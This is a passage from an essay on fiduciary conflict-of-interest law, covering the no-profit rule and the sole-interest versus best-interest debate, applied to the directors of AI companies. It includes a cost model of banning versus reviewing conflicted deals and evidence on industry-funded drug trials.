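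The House of Lords' decision in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966) is harder to accept. Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that held 8,000 shares, a minority stake, in a textile company. While acting for the trustees, he learned that the company was badly run and that its assets were worth far more than its shares. The trust had neither the money to buy more shares nor the power to do so under its terms. One trustee, an accountant, said he would not consider buying them under any circumstances. So Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought nearly all the remaining shares themselves, took control and sold off parts of the business. As a result, the trust's own shares rose sharply in value.

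Another beneficiary, entitled to five-eighteenths of the trust, sued for the same fraction of their profit. He won in all three courts, though only by three votes to two in the House of Lords. Lords Cohen, Hodson and Guest held that the two men had used information and an opportunity that came to them through acting for the trust. Only the trustees' informed consent would have been a defence, and the two men had not shown they had it.

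Viscount Dilhorne and Lord Upjohn dissented. They thought it too harsh to take the profit from men who had acted in good faith on an investment the trustees did not want. They also saw no conflict of interest. The supposed conflict was that the trustees might have asked Boardman whether a court would let them buy more shares, and even Lord Hodson, in the majority, called this "but a remote possibility". Lord Upjohn set out his "real sensible possibility" test in this dissent.

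If the dissenters were right about that, a fiduciary can break the no-profit rule without having a conflict. Lord Leggatt, one of the justices in *Rukhadze*, thinks this happened in both cases. The directors and Boardman would gain if the shares rose, and so would the company and the trust. The justification for making them give up their profit then has to be Lord King's in *Keech*, that trustees would otherwise try less hard for their beneficiaries.

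Directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic face a milder version of the rule. Delaware courts treat these cases as disputes over "corporate opportunities" and ask, among other things, whether the company could have afforded the opportunity itself, so the directors in *Regal* might well have won there.

### Rukhadze v Recovery Partners

Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a very rich Georgian businessman, died in February 2008. His assets were spread around the world, many of them hidden, and several governments claimed some of them. Eugene Jaffe's company, SCPI, started to recover and defend the assets for the family while it negotiated a fee. Irakli Rukhadze, Igor Alexeev and Ben Marson did most of the work, for SCPI and a related partnership.

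The three men fell out with Jaffe, disparaged him to the family, and resigned in May 2011. They then took over the job. In October 2012 they signed their own agreement with the family, which promised them a large payment once they had recovered more than $500 million. They reached that total in 2016 and were paid in 2018, after another dispute.

SCPI's successors sued. The trial judge found that the men had made $179 million after expenses. She let them keep 25% of it as an equitable allowance, the part of the gain that a court may leave with a fiduciary as payment for work and skill. That left them about $134 million to pay, plus interest. She did not decide whether SCPI would have won the contract if they had stayed loyal, but she found that SCPI would most likely have agreed to share the profits with them equally if nobody had broken any duty.

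In their final appeal, the three men argued that a fiduciary should hand over only the profits he would not have made "but for" the breach, the test courts usually use for damages. They said they owed nothing because they could have resigned earlier, without any scheming, and still won the contract. Failing that, they said they owed only half, because of the judge's finding about equal shares. Seven UK Supreme Court justices heard the appeal instead of the usual five, because accepting the "but for" argument might have meant overruling *Regal* and *Boardman*.

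All seven judges dismissed the appeal, and three of them, Lord Reed, Lord Hodge and Lord Richards, agreed with Lord Briggs's reasoning. In his view, a profit made from the office belongs to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary receives it, and the fiduciary has a distinct duty to hand it over, even if he has breached no other duty. For example, a director who pockets the rent from a building the company owns must hand it over even if he could have earned the same sum elsewhere.

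Lord Briggs also had practical reasons for rejecting a "but for" test. It depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the fiduciary usually knows more about than the beneficiary, so few beneficiaries would pay to sue. The test would also weaken the duty. A fiduciary must now avoid conflicts unless he has consent, but under the proposed test he could enter one as long as he could later show that he would have made the money anyway.

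The other three justices reached the same result by different routes:

- Lord Leggatt regarded an account of profits as purely a remedy for a breach. He thought that courts should apply the "but for" test to a fiduciary's gains just as they do to a beneficiary's losses, and that they already do. The three men still lost, because the breach was taking SCPI's opportunity. Had they resigned and left it alone, they would have earned nothing from it.
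- Lord Burrows also regarded the account as a remedy, but he would not let a fiduciary argue that he might have made the same money lawfully. If an agent takes a bribe, he wrote, it would be absurd to ask whether the employer might have let him keep some of it.
- Lady Rose accepted that businesspeople often set up companies for tax reasons and give little thought to the duties that come with them. But Parliament had put directors' duties into statute in 2006 without relaxing them, and she thought any change was a matter for Parliament.

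The disagreement could matter a lot in another case. In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), two sisters bought a hotel with a man who claimed to be putting in £500,000 in cash. His contribution was largely illusory and included a secret £369,000 commission from the seller. The sisters would still have gone ahead if they had known, but would have given him a smaller share of the profit. The Court of Appeal, by two to one, ordered him to give up all his profit from the resale. Lord Leggatt called that result irrational and would probably have taken only the commission, while Lord Briggs's reasoning supports taking all the profit.

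Academic lawyers also disagree on the point. Stevens, of Oxford, called the result in *Rukhadze* "clearly right" and preferred Lord Briggs's analysis, but regretted that Lord Briggs had also justified the rule as a deterrent. In *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, Wilde questions the court's approach and at least part of the outcome.

For AI stewards, I think the majority has the better argument. Almost anyone senior enough to run one of these companies could say that they would have become just as rich at a rival. That might be true, but no beneficiary could disprove it, and a rule that allowed the argument would let most stewards keep all of their unauthorized profit.

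*Boardman* may not remain good law, though. Lord Leggatt wrote that he would seriously consider departing from it in a case where the fiduciary was honest, the beneficiary gained, and only the fiduciary's own money could have produced that gain. Rukhadze and his colleagues met none of these conditions.

### Working out the payment

A court first identifies what the fiduciary received, including any fees, even if the fiduciary did real work for them. The Solicitors Journal's *Fisher v Dinwoodie* reports a later decision in which the judge held that such work should be recognized through the allowance.

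The court then asks whether the gain came from the fiduciary's position. Under Lord Briggs's test, it did if the profit owes its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or another advantage of the position, or to something the no-conflict rule required the fiduciary to avoid. He gave the example of a car maker's director who bets on horses and can keep his winnings. An executive of a racing stable can't keep his if his bets draw on what he learned at work.

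Some gains fail this test. In a Singapore case, three brothers used their late brother's small shareholding to vote for their own reappointment as paid directors. The majority shareholders would have reappointed them anyway, so the court let them keep their pay. In *Rukhadze*, the claimants also claimed a $54.4 million investment that the defendants later made to fund a lawsuit involving the Royal Bank of Scotland. The judge thought its connection with the recovery work was too weak.

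Next, the court deducts the reasonable costs of making the profit, and then it considers an equitable allowance, which is discretionary and roughly set. In *Boardman*, the judge ordered a "liberal" allowance, and the 25% in *Rukhadze* was not based on any calculation. Lord Burrows thought that someone who breaks the duty deliberately or cynically should normally get nothing, yet Rukhadze and his colleagues, who had resigned in bad faith, kept about $45 million. Lord Briggs saw some use in the uncertainty, because fiduciaries have more reason to comply if they know that they will almost certainly lose the profit and can't count on an allowance.

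The fiduciary then pays over the rest. A beneficiary who has lost more than the fiduciary gained can choose compensation for the loss instead, but cannot have both.

Sometimes the beneficiary can claim the asset itself. The court declares a constructive trust, which means it treats the fiduciary as holding the asset for the beneficiary even though nobody agreed to that. The judge in *Boardman* declared one over five-eighteenths of the shares. The scope of this remedy was unclear for a long time, and Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, described the cases as so confused that the Supreme Court needed to decide the matter. The UK Supreme Court settled it for bribes and secret commissions in *FHR European Ventures LLP & Ors v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014). An agent who takes one holds it on constructive trust for the principal, who may choose between the asset and a payment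 of its value. The asset is usually the better choice if its price has been rising, or if the fiduciary is going bankrupt, since the beneficiary then comes ahead of ordinary creditors.

### An example with numbers

Suppose Nadia sits on the board of an AI developer and owes it a trustee's duties. A chip maker that hopes to sell to the developer lets her buy $10 million of its shares, and she does so without asking anyone's permission. By the time she leaves the board, the shares are worth $100 million, and she sells them.

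Her gain is $90 million, because the court deducts the $10 million she paid. With no allowance, she hands over all $90 million. With an allowance of 25%, she keeps $22.5 million and hands over $67.5 million. She would struggle to justify an allowance of that size, since she only held the shares, whereas Boardman took over a company and reorganized it.

The result would be the same if half of the rise, $45 million, came from a general boom in chip shares. Nadia could buy the shares only because of her seat on the board, so the whole gain came from that position. She could argue that she would otherwise have invested her $10 million in another chip maker and made $45 million anyway, but that kind of argument failed in *Rukhadze*.

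The result would be different if she had already owned the shares, then worth $10 million, when she joined the board. She would keep the $45 million that came from the boom, because the boom had nothing to do with her office. If the other $45 million came from a large order that she steered to the chip maker, she would owe that gain less a 25% allowance, which is $33.75 million. If the order would have come without her, she can argue, like the brothers in Singapore, that her part in it made no real difference.

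In practice nobody would know that the split was exactly half. To estimate it, the court would have to ask how the shares would have done without the order, so it cannot avoid hypothetical questions altogether. An Australian court faced a similar problem in *Warman v Dwyer* (1995). Dwyer had diverted his employer's agency for Italian gearboxes to his own business, but the employer would probably have lost the agency within a year anyway. The judges ordered him to hand over two years' profits. They included the second year as an estimate of what he had gained by also taking the employer's staff and their know-how.

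If Nadia still held the shares the chip maker let her buy, the developer could claim them and repay her $10 million. The developer would then also get any later rise in the price.

### Gains other than money

People who control advanced AI may gain benefits other than money. They may learn about products before the public does, use a powerful model before anyone else can, become famous, or have the attention of governments.

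Inside knowledge is the easiest of these for a court to handle, because *Boardman* dealt with it directly. Suppose a director learns that her company will soon release a model that does most of what a listed software firm sells, and she bets against the firm's shares. I expect a court applying trust law would take her profit. She could argue that her company doesn't trade shares, citing *Aas v Benham* (1891), in which a partner used his firm's information to set up a company in a different line of business and kept the profits because that business was outside the firm's scope. But the trust in *Boardman* couldn't buy the textile shares either, and a racing stable need not be in the business of betting. Resigning first wouldn't help her, because the duty not to exploit such information continues after she leaves. She may still use her general skill and experience in a new job, so an engineer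 who learned to train large models at one company can do it at another.

The closest case to private use of a powerful model is *Shallcross v Oldham* (1862). The master of a ship could not find a customer willing to pay a good price for carrying cargo, so he bought some coal, paid the shipowner for carrying it, and sold it at the destination. The court made him hand over the profit because the ship was there to earn money for its owner. A director who used an unreleased model to trade shares or run a private business would be in the same position, even if she paid the normal price for access. It would be no defence that the company lost nothing. As Lord Leggatt explained, the owner is entitled to have the property used only for the owner's benefit, even if the owner would have made no use of it.

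If she used the model to plan her mother's medical treatment, she would have no profit to hand over, and a court could at most charge her for access. The case also assumes that the model belongs to someone else, here the company. A company that keeps its best model for its own use is using its own property, so the comparison with the ship's master doesn't apply.

Courts can't make a fiduciary hand over a reputation, but they can sometimes take the money earned from it. Lord Burrows said that a fiduciary who writes a book in their spare time may keep the profit, provided that the book uses no information gained through their position. It seems to follow that a fiduciary could have to account for the profits from a memoir full of boardroom stories. They probably wouldn't have to account for a better salary in their next job, since it mostly pays for general experience.

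Political influence is the hardest gain for the rule to deal with. Suppose the head of an AI company can get a meeting with any minister in the world, and uses those meetings to promote her own views on immigration. She has gained something valuable from her office, but a court can't use an account of profits to take it from her unless she turns it into money. Other rules help in some cases. If she uses the company's models or staff for a private campaign, she is misusing its property, and a court can order her to compensate the company for any loss. The no-conflict rule also helps, because the conflicting interest doesn't have to be financial. If she hopes for a government post, she should not be deciding whether to sell the government a surveillance system. But neither rule lets a court take away the influence itself, which may be worth more than shares to someone in her position.

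## Banning conflicted dealings or reviewing them for fairness

If Daniel would pay more for Mia's house than anyone else, she is better off selling it to him. Under the sole-interest rule, she could still cancel the sale later, so Daniel would not make the offer if he were well advised. Under the best-interest rule, he could buy the house and, if she sued, keep it by proving that the sale was prudent and in her best interest. Two American law professors set out the case for each approach in 2005. American law still uses both, in different fields.

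### Langbein's case for review

In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) proposed that courts should still presume a conflicted deal was wrongful but let the trustee rebut the presumption. The trustee would have to prove that a prudent trustee in the same position, knowing what was known at the time, would have expected the deal to benefit the beneficiary. Sincerity would not be enough. A settlor who preferred the strict rule could write it into the trust.

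The argument for reviewing conflicted dealings instead of banning them starts from how common conflicts are. A dentist who finds a rotten tooth also sells the crown, and a garage that finds a leak also sells the repair. Some cheat. In 1992, undercover investigators found Sears garages selling repairs that customers didn't need. A law could require one dentist to diagnose and another to treat, but the extra visits would cost patients more than the fraud does, so the law punishes abuse instead. Conflicts are common in trusts too. A trustee's fee reduces what the beneficiaries receive, yet American law allows reasonable fees because skilled people won't work for nothing. Parents often make one child the trustee of money that supports the surviving parent and then passes to the children, so that child inherits less when more is spent on the parent.

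This shows that nobody could ban every conflict. It is weaker support for letting a trustee buy the trust's property, because that conflict is easy to avoid. Langbein concedes that a trustee who must keep away from the trust's assets can still choose from every other investment in the world.

The historical part of the argument is stronger. English judges settled the strict rule around 1800, when the Court of Chancery was very bad at finding facts. Lawyers had to write their questions before hearing any answers, witnesses could be questioned only once, and nobody testified in person at trial. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge. In 1803 Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, despaired of any court finding the truth in most such cases. Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery suit. Modern courts can make trustees hand over documents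 and face cross-examination. Professional trustees also keep detailed records, and are now legally expected to tell beneficiaries about important transactions without being asked.

All this helps a beneficiary only after they have sued. Musk's lawsuit made Altman's holdings public, but Musk is one of the richest people in the world and could afford to bring it.

Langbein also argues that exceptions have left little of the ban in force. Section 802 makes exceptions for banks that, as trustees, place trust money in their own deposits and mutual funds. A trustee who is also a lawyer or an estate agent can usually charge the trust extra for that work. Even before the Uniform Trust Code, most courts refused to apply the strict rule to deals with the trustee's blood relatives. Most importantly, trustees have been able to ask a court for permission in advance for two centuries, and the court decides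 by the test Langbein wants, which is whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest.

Lawmakers have since loosened the rule further for some fiduciaries. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, which opposes the trend, quotes a model law on powers of attorney under which an agent who acts with care for the principal's best interest is not liable just because the agent also benefits. The trust code itself switches to the phrase "best interests" when a trustee votes shares or controls a business, which JD Supra's *Those Who Would Dilute the Trustee's Duty* calls a downgrade. Delaware has not adopted the code, but the Anthropic trustees' main power is also to vote shares, which they do to elect directors.

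The exceptions are weaker evidence than they look, because legislatures mostly made them for whole classes of deal, usually with conditions, and a ban with listed exceptions is different from a general right to defend any deal afterwards. Some may also reflect lobbying. Langbein rejects this explanation for the mutual fund exception, writing that "Institutional trustees do not own state legislatures", but also mentions lawsuits in which banks paid significant sums after allegedly moving trusts into their own funds without regard for the beneficiaries. In a footnote, Langbein discloses consulting occasionally for a large mutual fund organization and helping to draft the code's version of the exception.

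The last argument against the ban is that it prevents or punishes good deals. Suppose a trust has to sell a Monet to pay taxes, and the trustee puts it up for auction at Sotheby's and bids on it. Nothing the trustee could say would deter the world's museums and dealers from bidding, and the trustee can win only with the highest bid. The strict rule still makes the purchase voidable.

In a New York case, *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946), the executors of an estate had a good offer for a building, but one of them, Ely, thought Woolworth's would pay more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the building himself at the price already offered if neither sale went through. Neither did, so Ely had to buy it. Some years later a court let the beneficiaries undo the sale, although the judge had "no doubt" about the executors' motives and found the price fair.

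In *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), an Illinois woman had been leasing land to Colbrook, who was also her trustee. She died fifteen days before planting began. Colbrook renewed the lease to himself for a year because another tenant might be hard to find at short notice, and he told two of the beneficiaries. The court gave the trust all the profit from the crop.

*Kilmer* is hard to defend, since Ely's promise was a gift to the estate. *Gleeson* is a closer case, because it raises Lord King's worry in *Keech* about a trustee who wants the lease himself.

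Langbein expected professional trustees to keep asking for permission first, and thought the new defence would mostly help amateurs who did not know they could ask. In his view, the strict rule is harshest on people who have no lawyer or a bad one. AI companies and their directors can afford excellent lawyers, so this reason for leniency does not apply to them. But they might need to act before a court could answer, or without making their plans public, and Langbein accepts both as reasons to go ahead without permission.

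### Leslie's case for the ban

Leslie's *Trusting Trustees* (2005), an article about how far settlors should be able to waive trustees' duties, defended the strict rule. Langbein had read a draft and acknowledged that Leslie thought trustees were harder to monitor than he did.

Leslie compares trustees with company managers. Analysts and investors watch managers, the share price can fall if they do badly, and regulators can prosecute the worst offenders. Little deters a trustee except conscience and the risk of a lawsuit from the beneficiaries, who may be children or know nothing about finance. Shareholders who distrust the managers can sell their shares, but a beneficiary can't sell her place in the trust and may depend on it for her living.

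Langbein replies that beneficiaries find carelessness just as hard to detect as disloyalty, yet courts let a trustee answer a charge of carelessness on the merits. He also borrows an example from the trust scholar Lionel Smith, in which a pedestrian on a crossing is extremely vulnerable to drivers but is protected only by the ordinary law of negligence. The comparison isn't very good, because a pedestrian knows when a car has hit her and the driver gains nothing by it, whereas a disloyal trustee profits from the harm and has a reason to hide it.

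Fairness is also hard to prove or disprove. Leslie adopts the explanation that the law infers disloyalty from appearances because it is difficult to prove directly. Suppose Daniel buys Mia's house at the valuer's figure. Mia would struggle to show that advertising it for longer would have brought a higher price, and Daniel, even if honest, would struggle to show that it wouldn't have. Putting the burden of proof on him, as Langbein proposes, decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't produce more evidence.

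Leslie's other main argument is that a clear ban costs little to enforce. If a trustee bought trust property or sold property to the trust, there has been a breach, and nobody needs to hire experts. Settlors can rely on the rule without having to imagine every way a trustee might profit. The ban also helps keep trustees from even considering such deals, just as most people on a crowded bus never consider stealing a wallet and so never work out the odds of getting caught. If trustees see others dealing with their trusts and getting away with it, more of them may start to calculate. Leslie takes this point about habit from theories of social norms, without measuring it in trustees, so it is the least certain part of the case.

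The ban may also deter less than it seems to. A trustee who breaks it usually has to give back only the gain. If beneficiaries catch one such trustee in three, a trustee who takes $30,000 keeps $20,000 on average. Langbein also makes this point, and adds that the ban deters honest trustees from making useful deals. Both problems are real, but higher penalties or better detection would address the weak deterrence without abandoning the ban.

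Leslie and Langbein agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Leslie would enforce narrow permissions that a settlor gives with full information, such as one that lets a trust company keep shares in itself that the settlor already owned. Langbein accepts that a total ban is right where incentives are very bad and cheating is hard to detect, as with an athlete who bets on his team's games. They disagree mainly about whether a trustee who went ahead without permission should be allowed to prove that the deal was good.

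Langbein's argument for reviewing conflicted dealings is most persuasive for the Monet, where many outsiders set the price, the records are complete and a court could reverse the sale, while Leslie's argument for a ban is stronger when a deal has no market price, only the trustee knows its terms, and the people it is made for can neither monitor it nor leave.

### Charities, pensions and companies

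American tax law is stricter about insider dealings at private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, than at other charities. Under section 4941 of the tax code, almost any sale, lease or loan between a private foundation and its insiders triggers a tax, even if the foundation gets a bargain. A founder who sells the foundation a building at half the market price still owes 10% of the amount involved for each year until the parties undo the deal, and 200% if they fail to undo it in time. The few exceptions include reasonable pay for services the foundation needs and interest-free loans to it.

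Public charities, which usually have many donors, come under section 4958. Their insiders may deal with them at a fair price. An insider who gets more than fair value has to repay the excess and pay a 25% tax on it, with a 200% tax if they don't repay. If people without a conflict approve the deal in advance, using data on comparable deals, and the charity records their reasons at the time, the tax authority has to show that the price was unreasonable.

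Congress first tried reviewing private foundations' dealings with their insiders. From 1950 it allowed these dealings at arm's length, meaning on terms that strangers would agree to. By 1969 it had concluded that enforcing this standard took too much effort for uncertain results, and it imposed the ban. This history supports Leslie, because Congress changed its mind after nearly twenty years of experience. The looser rule for public charities fits the same reasoning if their many donors watch how they are run. Leslie doubts that nonprofits are supervised well enough, and later called for stricter attention to their conflict rules, as Jotwell describes.

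OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, filed its tax returns for years as a public charity. In substance, it now has something in common with a private foundation, because most of its wealth is a stake in one company whose board largely overlaps with its own. It is a separate and harder question whether the tax rules for charities apply to contracts made by OpenAI Group rather than by the Foundation itself.

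Pension law combines a ban with exceptions. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) bars the people who run a pension plan from arranging certain transactions between the plan and those connected with it, including its service providers. Taken literally, this would stop a plan from paying its record-keeper, so a separate section exempts necessary services "if no more than reasonable compensation is paid therefor", as quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case*.

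In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), employees complained about the fees that Cornell's retirement plans paid to record-keepers. The US Supreme Court resolved a disagreement among lower courts by holding unanimously that employees did not have to explain at the outset why no exemption applied. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025) explains that an exemption is a defence, so the defendant must raise and prove it. Langbein would place a similar burden on trustees, except that a pension fiduciary must fit the deal into a listed exemption. Groom Law Group's *Cunningham v. Cornell* points to language in the opinion suggesting that the exemptions also cover self-dealing by a fiduciary, which another part of the statute bans.

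The ruling makes weak claims harder to dismiss early. According to Seyfarth, the justices accepted that "barebones" complaints might now survive, but thought this couldn't override the statute's wording. For some protection, defendants could ask the judge to limit the exchange of evidence to the exemption if it clearly applies, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Supreme Court Lowers the Bar for Pleading ERISA Prohibited-Transaction Claims* (2025) suggests. Even so, a fiduciary with a fair contract may have to pay lawyers to prove that it is fair.

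Delaware company law relies on courts to review conflicted deals for fairness. If a deal lacks independent approval, insiders must prove that both the price and the process for reaching it were fair. *Tornetta v. Musk* shows that this review can come too late to undo a deal, even when insiders fail to prove it was fair. A Tesla shareholder sued in 2018 over a pay plan for Elon Musk worth up to about $56 billion. In 2024 the trial judge cancelled the plan after finding that the defendants had not proved it fair. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan because cancelling it would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The court awarded one dollar in damages.

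The 2025 amendments made a full fairness review easier to avoid. Most deals with a controlling stockholder now avoid it if either an independent committee or the other stockholders approve them. A deal to take the company private needs both approvals. At a listed company, the law also strongly presumes that directors are independent if they meet the stock exchange's tests. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the amendments. The amendments save time and money but rely heavily on colleagues to judge each other. Melvin Eisenberg, a company law scholar whom Langbein quotes, warned that directors are "unlikely to treat one of their number" as warily as they would a stranger.

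### A simple model

A small calculation helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Imagine a series of proposed deals in which a fiduciary has a conflict. A ban stops them all, so the beneficiaries gain and lose nothing. Under review, someone examines each deal and lets it through or blocks it. Let

- q be the share of proposed deals that are harmful;
- g be the beneficiaries' average gain from a good deal;
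- h be their average loss from a harmful one;
- e be the chance that review passes a harmful deal;
- r be the chance that review blocks a good one;
- c be the cost of reviewing a deal.

A proposed deal is good with probability 1 − q, and review lets a good deal through with probability 1 − r, so the average benefit is (1 − q)(1 − r)g. The average harm from bad deals that get through is qeh, and each review costs c. Review therefore beats a ban when

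(1 − q)(1 − r)g > qeh + c.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one deal in five is harmful (q = 0.2), and that review blocks one good deal in ten (r = 0.1) and passes three harmful deals in ten (e = 0.3). Suppose also that a good deal is worth 10 and a review costs 1. The left side is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2.

If a harmful deal causes a loss of h = 50, the right side is 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 + 1 = 4, and review is better than a ban by 3.2 per deal. If h = 500, the right side is 31, and the ban is better by 23.8 per deal. The two rules do equally well when h is about 103.

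The table shows how far each of the other estimates would have to move, with the rest unchanged, to reverse the result.

| Estimate | Value used | Ban wins at h = 50 if | Review wins at h = 500 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful deals (q) | 0.2 | above 0.33 | below 0.05 |
| Gain from a good deal (g) | 10 | below 5.6 | above 43 |
| Harmful deals passed (e) | 0.3 | above 0.62 | below 0.06 |
| Good deals blocked (r) | 0.1 | above 0.5 | never |
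| Cost of review (c) | 1 | above 4.2 | never |

When harmful deals do a lot of damage, making review cheaper or less burdensome for good deals isn't enough to make it better than a ban. Reviewers would have to catch about 94% of harmful deals instead of 70%.

The model assumes that everybody obeys the ban, which favours the ban. Suppose instead that one harmful deal in ten would go ahead secretly despite the ban, and that review would have missed those deals too. With h at 500, the ban still does better than review, because it prevents the other two in ten that review would have passed. It would do worse if almost four-fifths of the harmful deals that review misses also went ahead under a ban.

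The model also leaves out two of Langbein and Leslie's concerns. A ban that allows permission in advance, as trust law does, keeps some of the good deals, so it is worth more than zero. The share of harmful deals, q, may also depend on the rule. If Leslie is right about norms, people will propose more bad deals once they know they can defend them. In that case q should be the share under review, which nobody can observe while a ban is in force.

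### Putting advanced AI into the model

If a company overpays for electricity, a court can order someone to repay the money. But no court can undo the harm if a company releases a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, and if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall every copy. Such outcomes may be rare, but they can account for most of the average loss. If 99 out of a hundred harmful decisions each cause a loss of 50 and the other causes a loss of 45,000, the average is about 500. In the example, that one decision is enough to change the answer from review to a ban. People who disagree about h therefore disagree largely about how likely a catastrophe is, and past contracts offer little evidence on that.

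Secrecy makes harmful decisions easier to miss. AI companies keep their test results, training methods and many contract terms confidential, sometimes for good reasons. An outside reviewer sees only what the company chooses to show, and an inside reviewer may own shares in the company. Some deals, like the one for Helion's fusion power, have no market price for comparison. All of this raises e. Langbein trusts modern fact-finding because of records, disclosure and lawsuits, but people whom an AI system might harm have little access to any of them.

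Leslie's reason for treating company directors more gently is also weaker here. Investors can use the share price to judge whether managers are wasting their money, but it is a much poorer guide to risks that fall on everyone else. The price may even rise when a company takes such a risk to launch a product early. The public also can't sell its stake and leave, as shareholders can.

The main argument for review is that g could be far above 10. Many people at AI companies believe that if a careful developer holds back, less careful rivals will take its place. If they are right, a deal that keeps the careful developer in front might help prevent a catastrophe. With the other numbers unchanged, review is better than a ban as long as the loss from a harmful deal (h) is less than roughly twelve times the gain from a good one (g). Someone who thinks the gain and the loss are both on the scale of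 a catastrophe should therefore prefer review, even when h is enormous.

The claim about rivals isn't enough to support that conclusion, because g should measure how much more beneficiaries gain from this deal than they would without it. OpenAI may need vast amounts of electricity to keep up, but it can buy it from companies that Altman doesn't own, so the benefit of dealing with Helion is only its advantage over the next-best supplier. The argument is stronger if there is no other supplier, or if conflicts are so widespread that avoiding them would leave the company without chips, power or staff. The people best placed to estimate g also tend to be the ones who would profit from the deal, so a reviewer shouldn't simply accept their figure.

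The disagreements that matter most are therefore about h relative to g and about how often a reviewer would miss a harmful decision. The first includes how likely a catastrophe is and whether a particular deal helps to prevent one. Review is probably better than a ban for an ordinary supply contract, because the loss is limited and an independent expert can often check the price, but it is probably worse for a decision to release a dangerous model.

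### A mixed rule

A company could use both rules, banning conflicts in safety decisions and reviewing them for fairness elsewhere. Safety decisions would include whether to train or release a model, which tests it must pass, who runs them, and whether to tell the authorities about an accident. The company would review conflicted contracts for electricity, office space or ordinary software.

The ban works a little differently for safety decisions, because Daniel can simply not buy Mia's house, but somebody has to decide whether to release a model. Here a ban would bar anyone with a substantial financial interest in the decision from taking part in it. The company would lose what the excluded people would have added, mainly their knowledge, but it could keep much of that by letting them present the facts and answer questions before others decide. If the people who remain are competent, g is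 small, which strengthens the case for a ban. If nobody competent is free of a conflict, g is large and the ban may do harm.

Suppose a company faces 100 conflicted decisions a year. Ninety-five are commercial, with h at 50, and five concern safety, with h at 500. Using the illustrative numbers, reviewing all of them is worth 95 × 3.2 − 5 × 23.8 = 185, and banning conflicts in all of them is worth 0. The mixed rule, which reviews the commercial decisions and bans conflicts in the safety ones, is worth 95 × 3.2 = 304, because it keeps the commercial gains and avoids the expected losses on safety.

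Safety decisions can be hard to tell from commercial ones. A contract for chips looks commercial, but it may commit the company to payments it can make only if it releases its next model on time. A budget can leave the team that tests models short of money without mentioning safety. Insiders who want to take part would also have a reason to call a decision commercial, so somebody without a stake needs to classify it. In the example, treating a safety decision as commercial loses 23.8, while the opposite mistake loses only 3.2, so a doubtful decision should come under the ban if there is more than about a 12% chance that it concerns safety.

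Langbein's exception for the athlete who bets on his own games would allow the mixed rule, and Leslie's acceptance of narrow permissions could cover some commercial dealings if someone entitled to permit them did so in advance. OpenAI already has part of the mixed rule, since OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security. But that requirement restricts directors' reasons without excluding anyone from the decision. A director with a large stake in a supplier can still vote to release a model if the vote is based on the mission, and nobody else can see whether it was. The mixed rule would exclude that director from the vote.

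## Evidence on whether financial interests change judgment

The case for excluding directors with a financial stake depends on the assumptions that a stake biases even honest judgment and that other people can't correct for it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in medicine and finance. They have good evidence that financial interests change what people do, but much less evidence that people fail to notice the change.

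### Whether a stake changes decisions

Drug trials are the best-studied case, because companies pay for many trials of their own products and most published reports name the funder. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference either way.

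The company-funded studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, so careless methods don't seem to be the reason. They did better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), and the sponsor's money may have helped with that. But the studies' conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can also influence a study by framing the question or choosing the design (Medical Xpress, 2017).

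The main weakness of the review is that companies may prefer to fund trials of drugs that are likely to succeed. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) avoided this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer funded the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

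Much of the bias seems to come from which trials get published. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial and its main outcome before they start, may overcome it. That would be a remedy short of a ban, which matters for the choice of rule. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, examined drug trials in a public registry and found no suspicious cluster of results just above the threshold for statistical significance, as there would have been if researchers were manipulating weak results to reach it.

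Some smaller reviews found no effect of funding. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies in surgery, of which five found a link and six did not, though most of the 11 chose their samples fairly arbitrarily. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula, found that funding did not significantly predict the conclusion. But 32 of the 40 company-funded trials (80%) were positive, compared with seven of the 11 independently funded trials (64%). The ratio of these rates, about 1.26, is close to the one Lundh and colleagues found, but 11 independent trials were too few to distinguish it from chance.

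American pension plans are a more direct test of rules that permit conflicts of interest. In a 401(k) plan, employees save for retirement by choosing from a menu of investment funds. A fund company often administers the plan and helps the employer set the menu, and the law lets it include its own funds. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2016), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, collected the menus of 2,494 plans at 1,826 firms from 1998 to 2009. The same fund often appeared on many menus at once, so they could compare how the fund's own company treated it with how other companies did.

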